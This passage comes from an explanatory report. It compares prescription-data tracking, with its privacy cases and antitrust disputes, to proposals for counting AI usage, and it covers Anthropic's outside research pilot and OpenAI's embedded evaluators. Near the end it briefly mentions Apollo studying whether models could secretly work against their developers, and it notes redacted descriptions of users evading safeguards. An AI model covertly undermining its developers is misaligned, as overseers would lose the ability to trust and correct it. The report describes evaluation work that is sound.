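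About 2,000 doctors and patients had already sued for damages. According to the Korea Biomedical Review, the Seoul Central District Court found that the centre and IMS had broken the privacy law, because the encryption used until June 2014 was too weak to prevent someone from identifying patients. But the court awarded no damages. It saw too little evidence of harm, since the data had not leaked beyond IMS and nobody had used them in a crime. The time limit for claims had also passed.

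The courts disagreed about how likely re-identification must be for data to count as personal. The first civil court required a marked possibility, while the appeal court required only a reasonable one. In the criminal case, the Seoul Central District Court applied the stricter of these standards. It ruled that all three versions were personal data because investigators had decoded the letters easily and the matching tables connected the later codes to those letters.

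In that judgment of 14 February 2020, the court nevertheless acquitted the defendants from both the centre and IMS. To convict them, it had to find that they knew they could identify patients and were willing to handle the data in that form. The centre had kept encrypting the records and had no reason to decode them, and it had started collecting them before the privacy law came into force in September 2011. The court did fine a software company that was also on trial. The Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court Confirms SK Telecom Not Guilty* reported in 2024 that the Supreme Court had cleared SK Telecom, which prosecutors had charged over a separate electronic prescription service.

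Park welcomed the acquittals and expected that companies which tried to de-identify data would now rarely face criminal charges, even if their methods later proved inadequate. That may be fair to a company that made an honest mistake. But patients received no compensation, even though courts agreed that companies had shared their medical records in identifiable form without consent. A company that chose a weak code therefore had little to fear from criminal or civil cases, unless a regulator checked the code before the data left the pharmacy.

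## What competition problems did prescription data cause, and would AI companies face them?

A company that counts prescriptions for a whole country is hard to displace. For 25 years, competitors have fought with IQVIA and its predecessor IMS Health over access to its data and categories. A count of AI use could lead to similar disputes. Because AI companies would be supplying figures about themselves, a body that shared those figures among them could also help them compete less, a risk that is smaller in prescription tracking.

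### Why one company tends to win

A newcomer needs enough pharmacies to make its count accurate. IQVIA covers so much of the retail market that if it overestimated the prescriptions missing from its data by a fifth, its total would be only 1.2 per cent too high. The same mistake would make a newcomer's total 12 per cent too high if its pharmacies accounted for 40 per cent of sales. Drug makers would prefer IQVIA's count, and without their fees the newcomer would struggle to pay for more pharmacies' records.

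Past data are even harder for a new competitor to collect. A drug maker may want to know how a rival's price cut affected sales in 2019, but a data company founded in 2026 can get that year's figures only if pharmacies kept the old records and are willing to sell them.

Clients also organise their work around one company's categories, which makes switching expensive. A second company can still survive, as Symphony Health has in the United States.

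### The German brick structure

The dispute over categories went furthest in Germany, where IMS Health reported drug sales for small areas known as bricks. The European Court of Justice's *IMS Health* (2004) describes how the map developed. In the 1970s it had 418 areas, which mostly followed the boundaries of urban and rural districts. Drug makers wanted more detail, and by January 2000 IMS was using a map of 1,860 bricks and a finer one of 2,847. It drew the bricks to fit postcodes, population density, transport links and the locations of pharmacies and surgeries.

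IMS gave the map away to pharmacies and doctors' surgeries, which helped make it the industry standard. IMS also invited drug makers to a working group that met twice a year to suggest improvements. It later played down the group as a marketing tool whose proposals had affected fewer than 10 per cent of the map's areas, but its competitor said the group had been important in drawing them.

A former IMS manager who left in 1998 founded that competitor, Pharma Intranet Information. It first offered a map of 2,201 bricks, but potential clients were used to the IMS map and showed little interest. It then switched to maps of 1,860 and 3,000 bricks that closely resembled IMS's. IMS sued for breach of copyright, and in October 2000 a Frankfurt court barred Pharma Intranet from using the new maps. By then NDC Health, another data company, had bought Pharma Intranet. NDC offered to pay for a licence,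 but IMS refused.

Clients resisted a new map because its areas could cut across their sales territories. For example, a drug maker's representative might cover ten bricks around Kassel and earn a bonus on sales there. Suppose one area on a rival's map covers half of one of her bricks and half of a colleague's. If pharmacies in that area sell 1,000 packs, her employer can't tell how many to credit to each of them. The company could redraw its territories to fit the new map, but then some doctors would lose a representative they knew.

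The European Commission questioned drug makers and found several obstacles to adopting a new map. Some employment contracts specified the representative's territory, so companies would have to change them. They would also have to adapt their software and convert years of old figures. A rival would also struggle to draw a map that was both useful and different, because postcodes and pharmacy locations are the same for everyone.

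In July 2001 the Commission ordered IMS to license the 1,860-brick map, for a royalty, to every company then selling regional sales data in Germany. A European judge suspended the order that October, and the Commission withdrew it in August 2003, saying the matter was no longer urgent.

The Frankfurt court had meanwhile asked the European Court of Justice whether the refusal was an abuse of a dominant position. The judges replied in April 2004 that even a dominant company may normally refuse to license its copyright. A refusal to license the brick structure would be an abuse only if competitors could not do without it and three conditions all held:

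- The company asking for the licence intends to offer new products or services that the owner does not offer and that customers may want.
- The owner has no objective justification for refusing.
- The refusal would eliminate all competition in the market for the sales data.

The ruling helped NDC on the question of whether competitors could do without the map, because the Frankfurt court had to consider how far drug makers had helped to design it and what switching would cost them. The condition about new products was harder to meet. IMS argued that NDC wanted to sell an almost identical service, while NDC said its service would be new. The European judges left that question to the Frankfurt court.

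That condition suits safety data poorly. A regulator may want a second company to count the same thing in the same categories, so that it can compare the results. But a court might refuse that company a licence precisely because its count duplicates the first.

The Commission later secured access to the map by attaching a condition to an acquisition. In December 2014, more than 13 years after the first order, it let IMS buy part of Cegedim, a French company with its own pharmaceutical data business. According to the European Commission's *Commission approves IMS Health's acquisition of parts of Cegedim* (2014), IMS had to sell parts of its market research business and give third parties access to the brick structure. MLex's *EU conditionally clears IMS Health's acquisition of parts of Cegedim* (2014) noted that the Commission had feared less choice and higher prices.

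### Mergers and a long lawsuit in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, objected when IMS tried to buy its rival SDI Health in 2011. It was concerned about two kinds of market research. Medical audits estimate what doctors diagnose and how they treat it, and promotional audits estimate how heavily companies promote each drug.

According to the trade magazine MM+M, IMS had 53 per cent of the market for medical audits and SDI had the other 47 per cent. In promotional audits, SDI had 68 per cent, IMS 30 per cent and Cegedim 2 per cent. In *In the Matter of Healthcare Technology Holdings, Inc*, named after IMS's parent company, the FTC said that IMS's purchase of SDI would probably raise prices. The FTC allowed the purchase on condition that IMS sell both of SDI's audit businesses, and later approved the contract research company inVentiv Health as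 the buyer.

IMS did not have to sell SDI's other data. SDI was one of three companies that won the FDA's prescription-data contracts in 2011, but only the other two won the next large awards. The merger therefore probably left the agency without a third source for comparison.

IQVIA's longest dispute was with Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug makers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Health Tech Rivals IQVIA, Veeva End Dispute After Striking Deal* (2025), IQVIA sued in 2017, alleging that Veeva had misused IQVIA's trade secrets to improve competing products, and Veeva responded with antitrust claims. MLex's *Veeva Systems drops US antitrust case against IQVIA over data* (2025) says Veeva accused IQVIA of monopolising sales data and reference data, such as lists of doctors and hospitals.

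Veeva complained that IQVIA used its control of data to hold back competing software. If IQVIA refuses to license its data for use in Veeva's product, a drug maker may have to choose IQVIA's software even if it prefers Veeva's.

The two companies settled in August 2025. Neither paid the other damages, although Veeva paid law firms about $31 million, according to HLTH's *IQVIA and Veeva Systems End Eight-Year Legal Battle with Strategic Partnership* (2025). IQVIA (2025) announced that customers could now use either company's data with the other's software. The settlement solved the practical problem after eight years but left the antitrust claims undecided.

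The FTC made a similar argument about withholding data when it sued in July 2023 to stop IQVIA from buying Propel Media. Propel owned DeepIntent, which automatically shows online advertisements to doctors and other health professionals. IQVIA already owned Lasso, a direct competitor. According to Ramos in *FTC v. IQVIA Holdings Inc*, the agency alleged that merging DeepIntent and Lasso would substantially reduce competition in this kind of advertising.

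The FTC (2023) also alleged that the purchase would give IQVIA more reason to withhold key information from competing advertisers. A company needs data on doctors to advertise a diabetes drug to those who treat the most diabetes, and IQVIA sells that data. The more IQVIA earned from advertising, the more it could gain by denying rivals the data.

Judge Edgardo Ramos blocked IQVIA's acquisition of Propel Media on 8 January 2024 while the FTC's own proceedings continued, and the companies abandoned the deal. Gibson Dunn's *An Analysis of IQVIA/Propel Media and Its Potential Effect on Merger Enforcement* (2024) describes the ruling as quite favourable to the government on several key points.

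### When rivals learn each other's figures

Shared data can harm customers even if everyone has equal access to it. Suppose two companies each charge $20 a month for a similar service. Either could win customers by charging $15 if the other took a few months to notice. But if they exchange subscriber numbers every week, the other will see its rival's growth within days and cut its price too. Since each company knows this, neither has much reason to cut its price first. Customers keep paying $20, even though the companies have never discussed prices.

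Delay reduces this risk because old figures are less useful for spotting and answering a price cut. Combining several companies' figures makes it harder to tell whose sales have changed. Requiring a minimum number of contributors stops a company from working out a competitor's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

American authorities set specific conditions for these precautions in a 1996 policy on health care. They would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it and the data were more than three months old. Each statistic also had to combine figures from at least five organisations, with none accounting for more than 25 per cent of it and no way to identify a contributor's figures. The Justice Department and the FTC dropped the policy in 2023. That year Doha Mekki, a Justice Department official, argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms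 had made old data more valuable to competitors.

More general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, also described safe arrangements. Pillsbury, a law firm, says these were included to make enforcement more predictable. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. In February 2026 the agencies began asking the public what new guidance should cover, and listed information and data sharing as a possible topic. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

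European law also sets no fixed minimum for the age of the data or the number of contributors. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, much depends on how concentrated the market is, how old the data are and how easily someone could identify one company's figures. In the leading case, decided in 1998, the European Court of Justice upheld a ban on a system, run through a trade association, that gave tractor makers detailed figures on each other's British sales. A few large companies dominated the market, so the figures removed much of the remaining uncertainty about what competitors were doing.

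The danger remains even when an independent company holds the data. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, which collected figures from chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold them back as detailed reports. The department alleged that the reports helped processors raise prices, and that processors could often identify each other's figures even though the reports omitted names. It also alleged that Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to companies that bought meat.

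Prescription tracking gives drug makers a clear view of each other's sales, since IQVIA reports them brand by brand within weeks. But the records come from pharmacies, so drug makers don't have to agree with their rivals to reveal anything. The pharmacies, in turn, can't use the service to look up a competitor's sales. An AI company would be in both positions, supplying data on its own business and competing with the others that did the same.

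### A market total with three AI companies

Suppose three AI companies report their use to a custodian each week, and the custodian publishes only the totals. The figures below are invented.

| Sessions per week (millions) | Company A | Company B | Company C | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Coding agents | 60 | 40 | none | 100 |

For general chat, B can subtract its own 300 million sessions from the total and learn that A and C had 700 million between them, but not how they split it. If A has told its investors that it handles 500 million sessions a week, B can work out that C had 200 million.

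The total for coding agents gives even less protection. Everyone knows that C doesn't sell one, so A subtracts its own 60 million from the total of 100 million and finds that B had 40 million. The next week, the total rises to 104 million while A's use falls to 57 million. A now knows that B has grown to 47 million, and that B's latest price cut is probably working.

Publishing the figures three months late would give B a quarter to profit from its price cut before A could see the result in the data. Rounding totals to the nearest 50 million would also help. Both weeks would then appear as 100 million, and A could tell only that B had between 15 and 65 million sessions, but the custodian's rounding would also hide the growth from a safety researcher.

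Adding contributors does little to protect a dominant company's data. Suppose instead that A had 700 million general chat sessions, B had 250 million and C had 50 million. B could subtract its own figure from the total and get 750 million, only 7 per cent more than A's true number. If two new companies joined with 5 million sessions each, B's result would be 760 million, still within 9 per cent, because A would account for 69 per cent of the total even with five contributors. The old American limit of 25 per cent addressed this problem, but a market in which one company had half of all use could never have met it.

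Totals also prevent the comparison that was most useful with cerivastatin, which was between the incident rates of competing products. Suppose companies A and B each report 20 serious incidents with their coding agents, A in 60 million sessions and B in 40 million. B's rate is 0.5 per million sessions, about 50% higher than A's rate of 0.33. Anyone who has only the total of 40 incidents in 100 million sessions can calculate the combined rate of 0.4 but can't see that the two companies differ.

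One answer is to give a regulator each company's numbers promptly, since it doesn't compete with any of them, and give the companies and the public only older or rounded totals. The regulator would still need to be careful about what it published. If it announced that company B had 20 incidents and a rate of 0.5 per million sessions, company A could divide the first figure by the second and learn that B had 40 million sessions.

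Controlling AI usage data would raise somewhat different competition issues from controlling prescription data. A competitor to IQVIA would need contracts with many pharmacies, but a second custodian of AI data could reach high coverage with perhaps half a dozen AI companies. Each large AI company would therefore have more power over the custodian than a pharmacy has over IQVIA. For example, if company A stopped reporting, the general chat count in the table above would lose half its volume.

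The custodian's categories could cause the same problem as the German bricks. The custodian would have to decide, for instance, whether a conversation about a sick relative counts as medical advice or as companionship. Once researchers had years of data in those categories and regulators had written rules around them, a competitor with different categories would struggle to attract users. The custodian could easily prevent this by letting anyone use its classification from the start.

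The disputes over Veeva and Propel are relevant too, because a custodian that also sold AI products, advertising or analysis would have a reason to withhold data from its competitors in those businesses.

### The lawsuit over slowing AI

AI companies already face an antitrust suit over cooperation on safety. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to cooperate in slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded publicly the same day. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

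The plaintiffs argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would reduce the value of their subscriptions. According to Huamani's Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they also cite a July statement signed by senior employees of several AI companies. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

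The plaintiffs oppose a private agreement between competitors. They accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also do not object to the companies asking for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's version of the same report, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs may have difficulty proving that there was an agreement, since the main evidence described in the reports is a set of public statements.

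The companies' leaders described the legal position differently. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

Reporting usage figures would not slow anyone's development, so a shared count should be easier to defend than the conduct alleged in this suit. It would be harder to defend if companies used it to check whether rivals were keeping to an agreed slowdown. Usage figures would not show this well, because a company can stop training new models while its existing ones become more popular. Figures on the computing power each company used for training would show this better, but they would be riskier for competitors to share.

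### Exemption or guidance?

American officials have been skeptical of requests for an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that on 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations. He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (a "moat" is a barrier that keeps competitors out) later reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

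Some outside critics share that suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, though they too propose a way to organise talks on safety. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, is less worried. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that companies already have several legal routes to joint safety work, with differing degrees of protection and oversight.

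*AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collected antitrust experts' views on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most of the experts opposed exempting such agreements from antitrust law but thought guidance from the authorities would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

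Another expert cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision on the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous, and the Court refused to accept public safety as a defence. The expert worried that if such defences were allowed, regulators would have to weigh lost competition against other benefits, which is outside their expertise.

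In discussing slowdowns, the experts suggested that a company could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Such a letter would also suit a usage count well. The founders of a data pool could describe who would contribute, how old the figures would be before release and who would see each company's numbers. They could then change the design, if needed, before collecting any data. Pillsbury notes that the authorities have seen little antitrust risk in companies sharing technical details of cyber threats, which is a precedent for viewing safety information favourably.

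A letter would offer limited protection. It would not bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers in California, and a later administration could take a different view. The founders might also have to wait for it. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts, who favoured such letters, stressed that they should be prompt.

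## Who holds data on AI use now, and what have outsiders been allowed to see?

A shared count of AI use would need records from several organisations, because each sees only part of that use. When a worker at an insurance company asks an AI tool to summarise a claim, her employer and the software company that built the tool may both log the request, which may also pass through a cloud provider on its way to the model. If she uses the free version of ChatGPT at home, OpenAI has the whole conversation, but her employer has no record of it.

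| Holder | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Whole conversations in their own apps, and at least the volume of other traffic sent to them | Rivals' traffic; freely available models running elsewhere |
| Cloud providers that resell models | The volume of requests to several developers' models | Use of the developers' own apps |
| Routing services | Requests to many developers' models, measured in one unit | Customers who go straight to a developer |
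| Business customers | What their staff or users asked, and often what happened next | All use outside the business |
| Web-traffic panels | Visits to competing chatbots | What people ask; models built into other software |
| Public conversation sets | The full text of each conversation | Most users, and most recent use |

Business customers have knowledge of outcomes that nobody else on this list usually has. A hospital that uses AI to draft discharge letters can find out whether a wrong dose in a letter harmed a patient, whereas the company that made the model would normally see only the letter.

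### What AI companies publish

OpenAI's main study of ChatGPT covers free and paid personal accounts, but not business ones. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares several such studies, reports OpenAI's headline figures. By July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. More than 70 per cent of the messages were unrelated to work. These figures are well over a year old.

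Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a regular series called the Economic Index. In a February 2026 sample, computer and mathematical tasks made up 35 per cent of conversations on its chatbot, Claude.ai. The June 2026 edition classified 93 per cent of conversations as producing an "artifact", a figure that is hard to compare with OpenAI's figure for messages unrelated to work.

Microsoft has studied about 200,000 conversations with its assistant, Copilot. Anthropic and OpenAI each used about a million conversations for similar studies, according to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), an analysis of which work activities suit AI. All three companies sorted the conversations using O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation. However, they reported results at different levels of detail and sorted the conversations with different models: Claude for Anthropic,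 GPT-4o for Microsoft and GPT-5 mini for OpenAI. If one model tends to label help with a spreadsheet as mathematics and another labels it as office work, two companies could publish different figures for identical use. IQVIA avoids this problem by processing every pharmacy's records itself.

Outsiders also cannot check the reports. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that gathers and analyses real conversations with AI.

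For some business customers, even the AI company will not keep the conversations. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes a system, still in preview, for customers who do not let OpenAI retain their data. OpenAI's software would scan their conversations for serious abuse, discard them, and keep only "narrowly defined signals" of any abuse it found. Researchers could not later use those conversations to study new questions. OpenAI would presumably still know how much each customer used its models, because it needs that information for billing.

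### Records outside the AI companies

Businesses can also use Claude through cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex, according to an article on the February sample in PPC Land, a marketing news site. Amazon and Google can count requests to the models they resell, but how much they or Anthropic can learn about the content of those requests depends on the contracts.

Routing services hold the data most like a prescription tracker's. OpenRouter, for example, lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through a single account, much as a switch house passes claims between pharmacies and processors. *State of AI* (2026), a study carried out with OpenRouter, covers 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Tokens provide a common unit for competing products. But OpenRouter's customers are people who want to switch easily between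 models, and a bank that has signed a contract with one AI company doesn't need it.

Web-traffic companies recruit people whose browsers or phones report the sites they visit, then use this panel to estimate visits by the whole population. This lets them compare visits to ChatGPT and Gemini using one method, without either company's help, but they can't tell what a visitor wanted, such as a recipe or advice about an overdose.

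Some advertising and analytics companies receive more than that. Jazlan and Vekaria (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed a sensitive prompt into 20 popular chatbots and recorded where the websites sent data. Seventeen chatbots sent information to at least one outside company, and 15 shared the conversation's web address or identifier. Three sent readable text from both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors did. These companies collect the data to improve websites and sell advertisements, and the test does not show that any of them has used it to count AI use.

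Researchers without access to these records have to find volunteers. The best-known result is WildChat, a public collection that began when researchers at the Allen Institute for AI offered free chatbots, based on OpenAI's models, to people who agreed to share their conversations. The current version covers April 2023 to July 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found 37,845 Australian conversations in it. Each conversation comes with details such as the time, the model, the user's country and a coded version of the internet address.

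WildChat's users are an unusual group because they sought out a free chatbot on a site for software developers. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites research showing that heavy users dominate WildChat, compared with a random sample from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It still calls WildChat probably the best public dataset. The edition without toxic material is less useful for safety work because it leaves out many of the conversations that a monitor would most want to read.

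Other researchers ask people to donate past conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of how companion chatbots treat vulnerable users, started with 553 donated transcripts, 496 from Character.AI and 57 from Replika. It kept only 145 after removing role-play unconnected with the user's real identity and conversations too short to be useful. The donors chose what to share, so researchers can't estimate from these transcripts how common any behaviour is among the apps' millions of other conversations.

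### Anthropic's pilot

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups investigate their own questions using its usage data. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders of an AI company's own usage data. The groups were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic chose them partly because it already knew them.

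The studies used Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic had described in a 2024 paper. A researcher asks a question, such as what kind of guidance people seek, and Claude reads each conversation in the sample and answers it. For one conversation the answer might be "advice on ending a lease early". Software then groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a name and description for each cluster. The researcher might learn that 1 per cent of conversations were about housing problems, but would never see the conversation about the lease. If the question has fixed answers, such as low, medium and high, the tool counts them instead of clustering them.

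Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the steps from proposal to result. The partnerships began in February. Each group drafted its questions, and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped put them into a form the tool could handle. The team then tested the questions on WildChat, whose conversations the researchers could read themselves, and the researchers could revise their questions one last time. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the questions on conversations from April and May. Its staff checked every cluster by hand before releasing anything. The groups then had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a first write-up.

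Anthropic removed or edited a small part of the output from each study.

| Group and subject | Sample | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford: how people divide work with AI | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford: how people feel while using AI | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR: how much time coding agents save | About 250,000 from Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

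The Oxford figures leave out one question, for which Anthropic withheld all the results. In the other cases, Anthropic says it redacted only descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, and that it told the researchers why. It released most of the clusters describing what people had tried to misuse Claude for. Redacting the methods is sensible for public data, because describing one that works could help others copy it. But a regulator investigating misuse would want to know about those methods, and could read about them in confidence.

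The choice of accounts left a bigger gap. The pilot covered only Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans, which individuals use. It excluded Team and Enterprise accounts, as well as the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Conversations in a therapy app built on Claude, for example, would go through the API and so would not appear in the sample. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the sample included only people who had let the company use their data to improve its models.

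Anthropic's contracts let it review the researchers' work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It had no other say over the findings, and the groups could publish results it disliked. Anthropic asked for some corrections, which it says concerned descriptions of how the tool worked. The confidentiality ground is the most open to abuse, because a company has wide freedom to decide what it considers confidential. Still, these terms are much looser than IQVIA's, which require a client to get written consent before showing IQVIA's data to an outsider. Anthropic has also published the output that the groups received.

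### Early findings

The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude a consequential task, meaning one that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. People were most likely to hand over these tasks when asking for professional guidance, especially on law or money. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted, and people usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word.

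METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time than older ones. METR compared Claude's estimate of how long each task would have taken without AI with the time it actually took. Anthropic had picked weeks before and after a model release so that METR could compare the models. METR tested the estimates on an earlier study in which it knew how long developers had taken, and found that the estimated and actual times were correlated. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the estimates were the right size. If three tasks took one, two and four hours and Claude estimated two, four and eight, the correlation would be perfect even though every estimate was double the true time. An error like that would exaggerate the time saved, but it would matter less when comparing two models, because it would affect both.

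The Oxford researchers found that people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. For both findings, Claude judged its own behaviour and the user's mood from the same text, so a cheerful exchange may have led it to score both as warm. Anthropic's appendix gives another reason for caution, because the company's published accuracy checks covered conversation topics, not judgements about users' emotions or the model's behaviour.

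The Oxford and METR groups had not finished their write-ups when Anthropic announced these results. None of the studies set out to count harms.

### Could anyone identify a user?

Before publishing the data, Anthropic gave it to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, whose researchers had two weeks to try to identify users. Anthropic also gave them $1,000 of Claude credits, with more on request, and a document listing the privacy failures it wanted to prevent. These included linking a named person to something they had discussed with Claude, inferring a sensitive fact about someone, exposing a small group such as one congregation, and revealing an organisation's secret plans.

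The Imperial team identified nobody and found no breach of the document's terms. However, it linked one cluster with high confidence to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description contained phrases specific to that project. Many unrelated people used the software, so the link exposed none of them. Anthropic still plans to make the tool less likely to copy distinctive wording and to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster.

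American prescription data seem never to have been tested this well. IMS Health assessed its own methods and kept the analysis to itself, while Anthropic brought in outsiders and published the standard for their test. But Anthropic wrote that standard itself, and the test covered only the released results, not how the company stores conversations or uses them internally.

The appendix describes one weakness of hiding small numbers. In a cluster of 100 conversations, for example, Claude might rate each user's frustration as low, medium or high. If Anthropic published the figures for low (70 per cent) and medium (29 per cent) but hid the third because it covered too few people, a reader could subtract the first two from 100 and learn that exactly one conversation showed high frustration.

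That alone doesn't reveal whose conversation it was, and Anthropic doesn't count it as a harm unless it leads to someone's identity or a sensitive fact. It would be more worrying if the cluster were about employees of one recognisable company. The usual remedy is to hide a second number. If Anthropic also withheld the figure for medium frustration, a reader would know only that 30 conversations were medium or high, but a researcher studying moderate frustration would lose a figure that posed no risk.

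Minimum cluster sizes also make rare harms hard to find. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a problem that appears in 0.15 per cent of them would turn up about 375 times, but one that appears in one in 50,000 would turn up only about five times. The tool would probably drop those five or merge them with other conversations. Raising the minimum would protect users better but hide more of these cases. Anthropic could partly offset this by running the tool on a larger sample.

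### Errors that nobody outside can see

Hiding the conversations protects users but makes mistakes hard to detect. Claude's answers depend on how a researcher words the question. For example, Anthropic strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters for the Oxford question, which it withheld.

Questions that assume a problem are especially risky. If a researcher asks Claude "What did the assistant get wrong?" about 1,000 conversations, and only 50 contain a real mistake, Claude will tend to find something in all 1,000, so errors will look universal. Offering "nothing notable" as an answer would help. Anthropic strongly advises against drawing conclusions about harm from questions that lack such an option.

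The tool can also exaggerate problems because its instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so that real dangers do not go unnoticed. It may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and simple agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same conversations will also produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and warns against treating cluster sizes as precise measurements. For a safety count, the simple tallies would be more useful than the tool's descriptions.

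The outside groups couldn't spend weeks refining a question, as Anthropic's staff can, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, which has more casual and creative conversations than Claude's real traffic. Some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories when Anthropic ran them on its own data. Insiders can therefore measure use of Claude better than independent researchers can, even with the same tool.

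Anthropic also controlled each stage of the work. It drew the sample, ran the questions through its own model, checked the output and decided what to release. Nothing in the published material suggests that it skewed the results, and it says it did not steer questions based on whether the answers would flatter it. But readers can check a percentage only against Anthropic's output, not against the conversations. The Imperial team tested whether the data protected privacy, not whether the figures were right. The FDA noticed IQVIA's error in the weight of fentanyl sales because it had an older version to compare, which readers of a single study don't have.

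An auditor could test the figures without reading users' messages by writing artificial conversations, mixing them into a sample and checking whether the tool counted them correctly. The auditor would need Anthropic's cooperation. The test would reveal a badly worded question, but it would not show whether the sample represented real use.

The pilot was also slow and expensive. Anthropic paid for the analysis and describes the amount of work as an obstacle to expanding the programme. IQVIA publishes a national count every week, whereas the pilot produced three studies from one company in half a year. That is closer to commissioned research than to regular monitoring.

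### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI has since given outsiders deeper access, but to different records. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a programme in which staff from four independent organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company. They will look mainly at how models behave during training and when OpenAI's own employees use them. The plans do not include a study of how the public uses ChatGPT.

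The agreements differ in how much outsiders can see. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. OpenAI must approve the staff and covers Transluce's computing costs, but Transluce takes no payment. The staff may examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, along with the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from past training and testing. Researchers in Anthropic's pilot, by contrast, did not see any conversations with Claude.

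Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training based on rewards. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers understand how models work internally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared Goodfire's role to contract work, though he thought all four organisations were good choices.

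Critics expected more because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff may speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

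Most of these limits would matter less for a usage count, which does not require interviews or internal messages. But a custodian would need to know how the company defined a session and whether it left out any products. Employees who build the company's usage reports could answer both questions quickly.

### The dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that evaluators could publish freely. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published. Its main sources were two anonymous people familiar with the private talks.

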